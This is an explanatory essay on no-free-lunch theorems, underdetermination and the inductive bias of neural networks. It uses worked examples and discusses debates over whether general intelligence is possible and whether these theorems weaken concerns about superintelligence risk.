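# No-free-lunch and underdetermination arguments in AI safety

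## What the no-free-lunch theorems and underdetermination say

No-free-lunch theorems show that no method of learning or search does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits two or more hypotheses that disagree about unobserved cases. Both ideas descend from the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Past regularities do not logically guarantee future ones, and arguing that they will continue because they have so far assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

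AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and writers on the subject often use both ideas. Most current AI systems learn from examples, and any finite set of examples leaves some questions unanswered. Some writers have concluded from this that a machine cannot learn human values by observing people, that training will give AI systems the wrong goals, or that good behaviour in tests proves nothing about behaviour afterwards. Others have used no-free-lunch theorems to argue that general intelligence is impossible.

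### The theorem for learning

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the theorem that most of these arguments have in mind. The setting is very general. There is a finite set of inputs, a finite set of possible outputs, and an unknown function f, the target, that assigns an output to each input. A learning algorithm, or learner for short, receives m inputs with their correct outputs and returns an estimate of the whole function. Wolpert counted only the errors on inputs outside the training data, because a learner can get the training inputs right simply by storing them. Write E(C | f, m, A) for the average error C of learner A on those unseen inputs when the target is f. Then for any two learners A and B,

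Σ_f E(C | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(C | f, m, B),

where the sum runs over every possible target. If A does better than B on some targets, B does better than A on others, and the wins and losses balance exactly. The proof needs a mild condition on the measure of error: every prediction must have the same total error across all the outputs that could turn out to be correct. A simple count of mistakes meets this condition. Squared distance does not, since a prediction in the middle of the range is never very far off.

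Wolpert's example shows how strong the result is. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners, trains each candidate on part of the data and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the rest. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most. Nobody would use it, yet averaged over all targets, it does as well as cross-validation.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the corresponding theorem for search, where an algorithm tries candidate solutions one at a time to find one with a good score. All search algorithms that never try the same candidate twice, including random search, perform equally well on average across all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates.

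### A case small enough to count

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the reasoning behind the learning theorem with a small example about bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so a string of three bits, such as 101, represents a kind of bowl, and there are 2³ = 8 kinds. A target function labels each kind "yes" (tasty) or "no" (not tasty), so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions.

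Suppose the learner has the labels of the five kinds from 000 to 100, and all five are "yes". Of the 256 functions, 2³ = 8 fit the data, one for each way of labelling the unseen kinds 101, 110 and 111. For each unseen kind, four of these eight compatible hypotheses give the label "yes" and four give "no", so either prediction is correct under exactly half of them. Every learner therefore averages 3 × ½ = 1.5 correct predictions out of 3. Any set of three predictions is entirely right under one function, right twice under three, right once under three, and entirely wrong under one. Any other labels for the first five kinds would also leave eight functions, so the average over all 256 is also 1.5.

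The sum came out this way because each of the eight functions counted equally. A prior is the set of weights that hypotheses have before anyone sees the data, and a uniform prior gives every hypothesis in a chosen set the same weight. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an online explainer, illustrates the effect with dice. Someone secretly makes the function by rolling a die once for each input, then reveals some of the results, which don't help predict the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard the uniform prior as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that no learner does well under it.

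### Weights that favour short descriptions

Different weights give different results. Suppose we describe a function by giving a default label, which takes one bit, and then a list of exceptions, which take three bits each because that is how many it takes to name an input. "Always yes" takes 1 bit, and "yes, except at 110" takes 4. Let the weight of a function halve with each extra bit in its shortest description. Among the eight compatible functions, the relative weights are then 512 for "always yes", 64 for each of the three functions with one exception, 8 for each of the three with two, and 1 for the function with three. They add up to 512 + 192 + 24 + 1 = 729.

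With the same data as before, a learner that predicts "yes" for all three unseen kinds now averages (3 × 512 + 2 × 192 + 1 × 24) / 729, or about 2.67 correct out of 3. A learner that predicts "no" for all three averages 0.33, so the two no longer tie.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some hypotheses over others that are also compatible with the data. A learner needs such a bias to generalize beyond its data. A simplicity bias is a preference for functions with short descriptions or little structure. The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A typical record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits because no program that outputs it is much shorter than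 one that lists every toss.

Such patternless objects vastly outnumber the others because there are few short programs. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the chance of a uniformly random string of n bits having a complexity of n − k or less is at most 2^(1−k). For a string of 1,000 bits, the chance of saving 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000. Assuming a uniform prior over large datasets is therefore almost the same as assuming that the data have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues tested that assumption on real data by using trained neural networks to compress the labels in several tables of data and in two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most cases, the compressed labels took up far less space than a plain list, and for the image collections they could reject the hypothesis that the labels were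 uniformly random with extremely high confidence. They also found a simplicity bias in the networks themselves.

This is good evidence that the uniform prior poorly describes the problems people have set machines so far, but it does not refute the theorem. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) had already answered an earlier argument from short programs by pointing out that the argument assumes a particular prior and then finds differences between learners under that prior, which the theorem allows. Expecting the next problem to be as compressible as the previous ones is itself an induction.

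A further difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. A second language could have two odd words as its default labels. "Yo" means "yes" for the kinds from 000 to 100 and "no" for the kinds from 101 to 111, and "ney" means the reverse. Each exception takes three bits, as before. The function that switches from "yes" to "no" at 101 now has the one-bit description "yo", while "always yes" needs three exceptions and takes 10 bits, so the weights of the two functions are reversed.

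| Labels on the three unseen kinds | Number of functions | Correct if the learner predicts "yes" throughout | Correct if the learner predicts "no" throughout | Weight of each function in the plain language | Weight of each function in the "yo" language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three yes | 1 | 3 | 0 | 512 | 1 |
| two yes, one no | 3 | 2 | 1 | 64 | 8 |
| one yes, two no | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| three no | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 512 |

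In the "yo" language the learner that predicts "no" throughout averages 2.67, and the other learner 0.33.

Mathematicians have a partial answer, the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs from any other with the help of a translator, so an object's complexity in one language differs from its complexity in another by at most a constant, roughly the length of the translator. Sterkenburg (2026) explains the theorem's limits in *Solomonoff induction*. For two given languages, the constant becomes negligible relative to the length of the sequence as the sequence grows. But any particular dataset is a fixed sequence, and the difference can then be arbitrarily large, depending on which languages are chosen. In the oatmeal case, a translator would be longer than every description in the table.

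Sterkenburg examines Solomonoff induction, the most ambitious attempt at a learner without restrictive assumptions. It considers every computable pattern and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can run it exactly, and an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable method could do the same job. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence by giving probabilities to 0 and 1, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and then adding a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The program's predictions never settle on the right answer for this sequence, but the sequence is computable, so some other program predicts it perfectly. The argument uses no prior, uniform or otherwise, and it applies to every actual learner, so each one has an inductive bias that suits some problems and fails on others. *Understanding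 Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes that useful inference needs a non-uniform prior or, in statistical methods without priors, a non-uniform choice of hypotheses to test, and that the theory leaves this choice to human designers.

### Whether the theorem rests on the uniform prior

Wolpert has objected for years to dismissing the theorem as a fact about an imaginary, patternless world. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) argues that the theorems do not only concern a uniform prior, because there are, loosely speaking, "as many priors" under which learner A does better than learner B as the other way round. The two languages in the table give a mirror-image pair of priors, one favouring "yes" on the unseen kinds and the other favouring "no". By symmetry, averaging over all possible priors gives every target function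 the same average weight, which brings back the original sum. Wolpert concludes that the remark "the real world is not uniform" does not by itself support any particular learner, and that a learner's defender has to name the non-uniformity and show that the learner suits it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same problem recurs when the argument moves up to priors. Counting priors and finding "as many" on each side means weighting them equally, and the critics had already questioned equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think Wolpert misplaces the burden of proof, because whoever claims that all learners are equivalent should justify the weights behind that claim. They seem right about this. Wolpert's more modest point still holds, though, since they agree that a learner that works from data alone must have a bias that fits some situations and not others.

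*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that search algorithms perform equally on average exactly when functions that differ only by a reshuffling of scores among the candidates have equal weight. The search theorem therefore doesn't require a fully uniform prior. The plain-language weights in the oatmeal case meet the equal-weight condition because they depend only on how many kinds are tasty, not on which ones. They help a learner predict labels but give a searcher no reason to try one unseen bowl before another. Igel and Toussaint add that the sets of problems people face in practice are unlikely to have the required symmetry.

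Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model. The user supplies the model, which is a set of candidate functions or a prior that carries the user's assumptions. It is sensible to ask such a method to do as well as possible given the model. For example, empirical risk minimisation picks the function with the fewest errors on the training data from a set F of candidates. With n training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate in F by at most √(ln|F| / 2n), where |F| is the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.9 percentage points. A method that instead picks the candidate with the most training errors has an expected error within the same margin of the worst candidate's. Relative to the model, then, there is good reason to prefer empirical risk minimisation.

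This guarantee and Wolpert's theorem are both true. Under a uniform prior on a large set of inputs, nearly every candidate is wrong about half the time. The best candidate is then hardly better than the worst, so a guarantee of coming close to the best is useless. It becomes useful when F contains a good candidate, which mathematics can't ensure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede this, and say that justifying the model leads back to Hume's original problem. The guarantee also requires that training examples and later cases come independently from the same source. Many AI safety worries are about systems that meet situations unlike those in their training, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

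### Underdetermination and "grue"

Philosophers of science reached a similar conclusion without using averages. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction about a planet's path relies on a theory of gravity and on assumptions about telescopes, the atmosphere and other nearby bodies. If the prediction fails, logic alone does not determine which of these is false. W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all human knowledge in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

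Nelson Goodman's version, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), is closest to machine learning. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a fixed future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

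Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems artificial, with a date hidden inside it, depends on which words a speaker starts with. His argument adds the word "bleen", for objects that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so "green" would be the word with a date in it. "Yo" and "ney" in the oatmeal case are a small-scale version of "grue" and "bleen". Goodman concluded that the form of an inference does not determine whether an extrapolation is good. He looked instead to how the words had been used, since people have used "green" successfully in many past predictions and have never used "grue". Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the no-free-lunch theorems avoid the question of which extrapolations are proper, because they cover every rule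 of extrapolation, including grue-like ones.

The green and grue hypotheses need not be equally credible just because they fit the same data. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in "Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination" (1991) that evidence can support one theory more than another that fits the same data, because a theory can draw support from observations it does not itself predict. For example, the theory of continental drift implies that regions of the earth once had different climates, and also that old rocks show a different magnetic alignment from recent ones. Magnetic measurements support the theory and therefore also support the claim about climate, although that claim alone predicts nothing about magnetism. They do not support a rival claim that fits the same climate records but has no connection with drift. Laudan and Leplin added that theories that fit the data equally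 well often do so only temporarily, because instruments improve and background knowledge changes.

Probability theory gives the same objection a compact form. If two hypotheses both predict the data with certainty, then observing the data leaves the ratio of their probabilities where it was:

P(h₁ | data) / P(h₂ | data) = P(h₁) / P(h₂).

Hypotheses that fit the data equally well are equally probable after we see the data only if they were equally probable before. An argument that uses underdetermination to conclude that we have no idea which hypothesis is true therefore needs a premise about priors, which is often unstated.

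### The principle of indifference

The usual source for that premise is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. For a die of unknown make, with six faces that look alike, it gives each face a probability of one sixth. The rule causes no trouble as long as everyone agrees on the list of possibilities, but Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that different ways of listing them can give conflicting probabilities.

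If a chord is drawn at random across a circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? One way to be indifferent is to fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and let the other end fall anywhere on the circumference with equal probability. The corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side exactly when its other end falls on the arc opposite the fixed corner, which gives a probability of 1/3.

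One can also be indifferent about the chord's distance from the centre, treating all distances from zero to a full radius as equally likely. Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, and chords closer than that are longer, so the answer is 1/2. Or one can be indifferent about where the chord's midpoint falls inside the circle, giving equal areas equal chances. The chord is longer than a side when its midpoint falls within a circle with the same centre and half the radius. That circle covers a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

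Each calculation is correct, but they differ in what they treat as equally likely, and the words "at random" do not specify this. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that they do for this problem, because the answer should not change if someone moves or enlarges the circle, and only 1/2 passes that test. But other puzzles of the same type have no such symmetry, and requiring symmetry already assumes something about how the chords are produced.

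The same paradox arises for the uniform prior in Wolpert's theorem if someone presents that prior as the absence of assumptions. In an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and a learner has to predict a cube's size from its other properties. If the possible outputs are "side of at most 1 centimetre" and "side of more than 1 centimetre", a uniform prior gives the small cubes a probability of 1/2. If the outputs are instead four bands of face area, each 1 square centimetre wide, the small cubes are those in the lowest band, and their probability is 1/4. With eight bands of volume, each 1 cubic centimetre wide, it is 1/8. The small cubes are the same in all three cases, so anyone who takes each uniform prior to express pure ignorance gives the same outcome three different probabilities. Picking one description as the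 right one removes the contradiction, but that choice is an assumption about the problem.

This problem does not affect the theorem itself, which takes the set of outputs as given. Wolpert also denies that the uniform prior is meant to express ignorance, and describes it as a mathematical tool for comparing learners. The problem does affect arguments that go from "nothing is known about which hypothesis is true" to "all of them are equally likely", because anyone making such an argument must first specify what is being counted.

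### Questions for any argument of this kind

Three questions bring out the premises that such arguments tend to leave unstated.

1. Which set of hypotheses is under comparison? Someone who predicts what training will produce might count goals, rules of behaviour, or settings of a neural network's internal parameters. Many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, and many goals can recommend it, so equal weights on one of these sets usually mean unequal weights on the others.

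2. What weights do the hypotheses get, and why those? The weights may come from a uniform prior, from description length in some language, or from measurements of what learners of a given type do when the data leave the answer open. Only the measurements are evidence about an actual learner.

3. Is the conclusion an existence claim or a likelihood claim? An existence claim is that some bad hypothesis fits the data. A likelihood claim is that training or inference will probably pick one. In the oatmeal case a function that turns to "no" on every unseen kind certainly exists, whatever the weights. Its probability is 1/8 under the uniform prior, 1/729 under the plain language and 512/729, about 70%, under the language with "yo" in it.

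## The claim that no free lunch rules out general intelligence

Several writers have used the theorem to argue that no machine can be generally intelligent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term usually means a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. A superintelligence would be far more capable.

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, gave an early version of the argument in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until AI far exceeds human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

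Chollet argued from the no-free-lunch theorem that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", since no algorithm beats random chance across all possible problems. He inferred that intelligence only makes sense relative to a particular problem, and that humans are specialized in being human just as an octopus is specialized in being an octopus. He concluded that engineers could not make a mind ever more intelligent by improving its brain alone, because its body, senses and surroundings would have to develop along with it.

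The neuroscientist Erik Hoel reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He admitted that the theorem covers all possible problems regardless of how likely they are, so he relied on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that getting better at some problems means getting worse at others. He compared superintelligence to an organism fitter than every other organism in every environment, which he wrote can be defined but could not exist. It would have to tolerate heat better than deep-sea vent bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas.

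Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, give a more detailed version in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether each definition of AGI is feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. They argue that definitions covering anything computable are infeasible, because under the theorem no single algorithm works best for every problem, and that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because humans are specialists too. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the best human chess player ever, but he loses to computer programs that are not hard to write.

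So even in this paper, the theorem counts against only some definitions of AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues object to calling such a system "general", but they do not claim that it is impossible to build.

### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

LeCun and Hassabis argued about this in public in December 2025. LeCun told a podcast that people think they are general but that this is "simply an illusion", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he held that a general system can in principle learn anything computable,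 given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He also found it remarkable that humans had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if a brain could in principle carry out any computation, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". On this view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

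Hassabis's claim is too strong as it stands. A universal computer can run any program, but a learner also has to find the right program from data, and by Putnam's argument no computable method always does so, however much time and memory it has. The claim is more defensible if he means that people and large models can learn a very wide range of things, especially with instruction. The rejoinder doesn't contradict that weaker claim, because a tiny fraction of all possible problems can still include every problem that anyone has ever wanted to solve.

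The two men's views on machines were closer than they appeared in the exchange. Fortune (2026) reported that both said at Davos in January 2026 that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence. In an interview in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He cited the no-free-lunch theorems in the same interview only to explain why he rejects the word "general".

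### An average over mostly patternless problems

The theorem limits what machines can do only if average performance over all functions reflects performance on the tasks people care about, and it reflects very little of it. Objects with 20 yes-or-no features come in 2²⁰ kinds, about a million, so there are about 2^1,000,000 ways of labelling them "yes" or "no". Suppose people care about a billion billion of these functions, and a machine learns every one of them better than any human can. By the theorem, the machine must do worse than humans on average over the remaining functions, but if the loss is spread evenly, it is less than one part in 2^1,000,000 on each. Nobody needs to predict these remaining functions, and nearly all of them are patternless, so neither the machine nor a human can reliably beat chance on them.

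In the interview, LeCun summarizes the theorems as showing that any learning system can learn only "a small number of tasks" efficiently. The fraction of tasks is small, but calling the number small is misleading. Up to 2^1,000 of the labellings in the example could have a description of 1,000 bits or less, which is a negligible share of the total but far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Compression results from Goldblum and colleagues suggest that the tasks people give machines come largely from this structured minority.

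The inference would also rule out general intelligence in people. Averaged over all functions, a human learner does no better than an octopus or a random guesser. Yet the same person can learn to drive, cook, speak a second language and practise medicine, so a tie on that average doesn't rule out broad competence. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans can quickly learn a wide range of impressive things, but they keep their thesis by declining to call this general. In that case, the theorem doesn't forbid the ability humans have, and a machine could have it too. If, as in their chess example, the best human player is poor by the standards of cheap software, there is also plenty of room above human level.

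Legg and Hutter's definition of "universal intelligence" escapes the theorem for a different reason. It adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Because the weights are unequal, agents can differ in their scores. Hoel says humans would score low because they are bad at most possible problems, but the score also depends on how much weight each problem gets. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition unfeasible because strong performance across so many environments would take infinite resources. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

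### How much generality costs in coin flips

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky explains how one learner can be more general than another despite the theorem. Imagine predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, this is 151/227, or about 67%. The rule's estimate starts at 50% and approaches the coin's actual bias as the flips come in.

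A standard score for such rules adds −log₂ p bits for each flip, where p is the probability the rule gave to the side that came up. Lower totals are better. A constant prediction of 50% adds exactly one bit per flip. The expected totals over 1,000 flips are as follows.

| Rule | Fair coin | Coin with 73% heads | Coin that always lands heads | Strict alternation of heads and tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
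| Always 50% heads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% heads | 1,172 | 841 | 454 | 1,172 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,004 | 846 | 10 | 1,005 |

The fair-coin column is also the average over all 2^1,000 possible sequences with equal weights, which is the average used in no-free-lunch arguments. No rule can get below 1,000 bits on that average. Because Laplace's rule can learn any bias, it uses about 4 bits more than 1,000 on a fair coin, but 990 fewer than 1,000 on a coin that always lands heads. It also uses only about 4 bits more than a rule with the correct 73% built in, before the totals are rounded.

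Laplace's rule can't exploit strict alternation, because it counts heads and tails and ignores their order. A person would soon spot the pattern. Yudkowsky therefore ranks the fixed 73% rule, Laplace's rule, a human and Solomonoff induction from least to most general, where a more general method does well in a wider range of environments like those the real world tends to produce. He accepts that all this depends on the world having patterns. People can work on the Moon because induction still works there, but they would fail in a universe where each measurement of an electron's charge was unrelated to the last.

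The ranking contradicts Chollet's inference from "no algorithm wins on every problem" to "there is no such thing as general intelligence". It is consistent with the theorem itself, which compares learners under a different set of weights. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticized the inference more bluntly, calling the theorem a trivial statement about random instances of a problem.

### The energy-budget argument

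Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spends a finite amount of energy on a finite set of tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many tasks, because each task's share in the second system approaches zero. This is a separate claim from Wolpert's theorem, though they introduce it as another way of framing the theorem. Wolpert's theorem holds even for a learner with unlimited energy and computing time, and the energy argument, unlike the theorem, doesn't need equal weights on all functions.

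The argument needs two other assumptions. The first is that a system must divide its energy among all the tasks in advance, but a learner can wait until a task comes up and study it then. The second is that work on one task does little to help with the rest. That would be true if tasks were unrelated, but Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share structure. They say tasks can also interfere with one another, an effect called negative transfer, and they expect a system that handles both protein folding and laundry to do worse on proteins than a specialist. They make an exception for a system that divides itself into specialized parts and sends each task to the right one. This is a large concession, because to its users such a system would be a single machine that can do many things.

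The specialist's advantage also depends on whether computing is scarce. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* includes a standard result about predictors that combine other predictors. If the combination gives specialist i a starting weight wᵢ, its total loss on any data exceeds that specialist's by at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits. A combination of a million equally weighted specialists is therefore never more than about 20 bits worse than the best of them, however long the data run. Covering a million specialities can thus sacrifice very little accuracy, but it takes far more computing than using one specialist, because the combination has to run all million.

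The energy argument is therefore partly right. When resources are fixed and tasks have little in common, specialists will often outperform generalists. But this comparison assumes that the systems have equal resources, and it doesn't limit machines to human-level performance. If a machine had 10,000 times the resources of a human expert and divided them evenly among 1,000 occupations, it would still have ten times the expert's resources in each.

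The theorem does imply that any capable learner needs assumptions that fit its world. Wolpert expresses this as a sum over problems, with an algorithm's performance on each one weighted by the probability of meeting it. A good algorithm does well on the problems it is likely to meet. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI by a similar average, over a stated mix of tasks and with a stated resource budget. On this account, the claim that a system is generally intelligent is incomplete, and so neither true nor false, until someone specifies the tasks and the budget. This is a sensible requirement, and anyone can meet it by, for example, listing the tasks that people do for pay.

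### The argument as a reply to safety concerns

The argument matters for safety because people have used it to dismiss the risk from superintelligence. Hoel used his version to argue that the danger had been "radically overblown". AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, responds to people who cite the theorems as evidence that worries about AGI are overblown. It says that AGI only has to perform well in one universe, ours.

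The worry about superintelligence has only ever required a system that is much better than people at the things that bring power, such as scientific research, programming, planning and persuasion. The system need not be best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks that humans cannot do. A system that met this goal would have all the abilities listed above, whether or not anyone called it general. The worry would be much the same if the abilities were spread across many specialist models working together towards the same end.

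Hoel's principle that every gain brings a loss elsewhere also gives the claim little support. As a reader pointed out in a comment on his essay, humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only for a system already as good as its resources allow, and nobody has shown that humans are near that point. Yudkowsky calls the underlying mistake "bounded, therefore harmless" and gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still too hot for a flame-resistant suit to protect anyone.

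These replies do not address other reasons for doubting the risk. LeCun's main reason is that an intelligent system need not want to dominate anyone, which is a claim about goals. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems AGI's builders would have to model. Chollet also argued that progress depends on tools, culture and experiment as well as brains, and that bottlenecks in any of these would slow an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human. It is strong evidence that a machine can overtake centuries of human learning in one field, but weaker evidence about research in general. This is because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games without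 waiting for anything in the outside world.

Hoel also cited the AI of 2017, when separate programs played games, filtered spam and flew planes, and a network trained for one task usually did badly at another. This evidence is now out of date. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, described the models of 2026 as strong at code and mathematics, with reasoning that keeps getting more general, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. In a later note on his essay, Hoel acknowledged that single systems now do very well across multiple tasks without the switching between modules he had described. He now expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

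## What neural networks learn when the training data leave the answer open

Most of the AI systems that worry safety researchers are neural networks, so predictions about what training will produce depend on the inductive bias of neural networks. Researchers have measured this bias directly in small networks, but the evidence about large ones is less direct.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Input numbers pass through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed operation, the activation function, to the total. The most common activation function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's error on samples of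 data.

Many networks have more parameters than training examples and can fit almost any labels. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2016 by training networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The networks memorized the random labels, taking not much longer than they took to learn the correct ones. Such a network must therefore have parameter settings that give the correct labels on the training images and random labels on all the others. Yet networks trained on correct labels usually do well on new images.

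### Why random parameters do not give random functions

A network's architecture, the arrangement of its neurons and connections, determines which function each setting of the parameters produces. Researchers call this correspondence the parameter-function map. Many settings can produce the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

A single neuron is enough to show this. It has one input x, which is 0 or 1, a weight w and a constant b, and it answers "yes" when wx + b is above zero. Suppose we draw w and b independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. When x = 0, the answer depends only on the sign of b. When x = 1, it depends on the sign of w + b. The two answers differ only when w has the opposite sign from b and is larger in size, which happens a quarter of the time.

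| Answer at x = 0 | Answer at x = 1 | Probability if all functions are equally likely | Probability with random w and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| no | no | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| yes | no | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| no | yes | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Suppose the training data consist of one example, "yes" at x = 0. Two functions fit it, "always yes" and "yes at 0, no at 1". If we weight all functions equally, each of these two has a probability of 1/2. If we instead keep drawing w and b until the neuron fits the example, we get "always yes" three times out of four. The example doesn't favour either function, so the difference comes entirely from the parameter-function map.

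Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured the effect in a larger network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The network has seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons each and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs can take 2⁷ = 128 combinations of values, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the untrained network's parameters and counted how often each function appeared.

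If all functions had been equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly not have produced the same function twice. In fact some functions appeared again and again, and the frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size can reveal. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r was close to

1 / (ln(2¹²⁸) × r), or about 1 / (89r).

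This formula gives the top function a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ under a uniform prior. If the formula holds for the whole ranking, the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. That range is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws are enough to measure only about the top ten orders.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that all the high-probability functions were also simple. They measured simplicity by writing each function as a string of 128 labels and computing its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string repeats earlier stretches of itself. Other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

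Theory predicts a pattern of this kind. An upper limit on the probability of a function f, from earlier work by Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis, is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The reasoning starts from the fact that we can give common outcomes short codes. An outcome with probability p needs a code of only about log₂(1/p) bits, so a function that comes up once in a thousand draws needs about ten. If the parameter-function map is itself simple, a short program can work out the whole code book and turn the code back into the function. A common function therefore always has a short description, and a function without one must be rare.

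The limit doesn't prove that a network has a simplicity bias, because a map that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions the same probability would also satisfy it. The sampling experiment was needed to show that the bias exists and is large.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) explains where the extra weight on simple functions comes from. It studies a learner that picks parameters uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but it has no built-in bias toward simple functions. Suppose a small network, w neurons wide, computes the true function, and we build it into a big network W neurons wide and D layers deep. In each layer, we have to control the roughly w × W connections that lead into the working neurons. The remaining parameters can take almost any value. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, that means controlling about 100,000 parameters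 out of about 9 million, so the settings that compute the true function fill a comparatively large volume.

The proof then compares this volume with the volume of bad settings that also fit the data. A function that is wrong on a fraction t of cases gets n random examples right with probability (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−tn). Each new example removes more of the bad settings and none of the settings that compute the true function. Once n is large enough compared with w × W × D, nearly all the remaining volume consists of good settings. The number of examples needed depends much more on the size of the small network than it would if all W² × D parameters counted equally. Madhow and Wang also prove a weaker guarantee for training data with some wrong labels.

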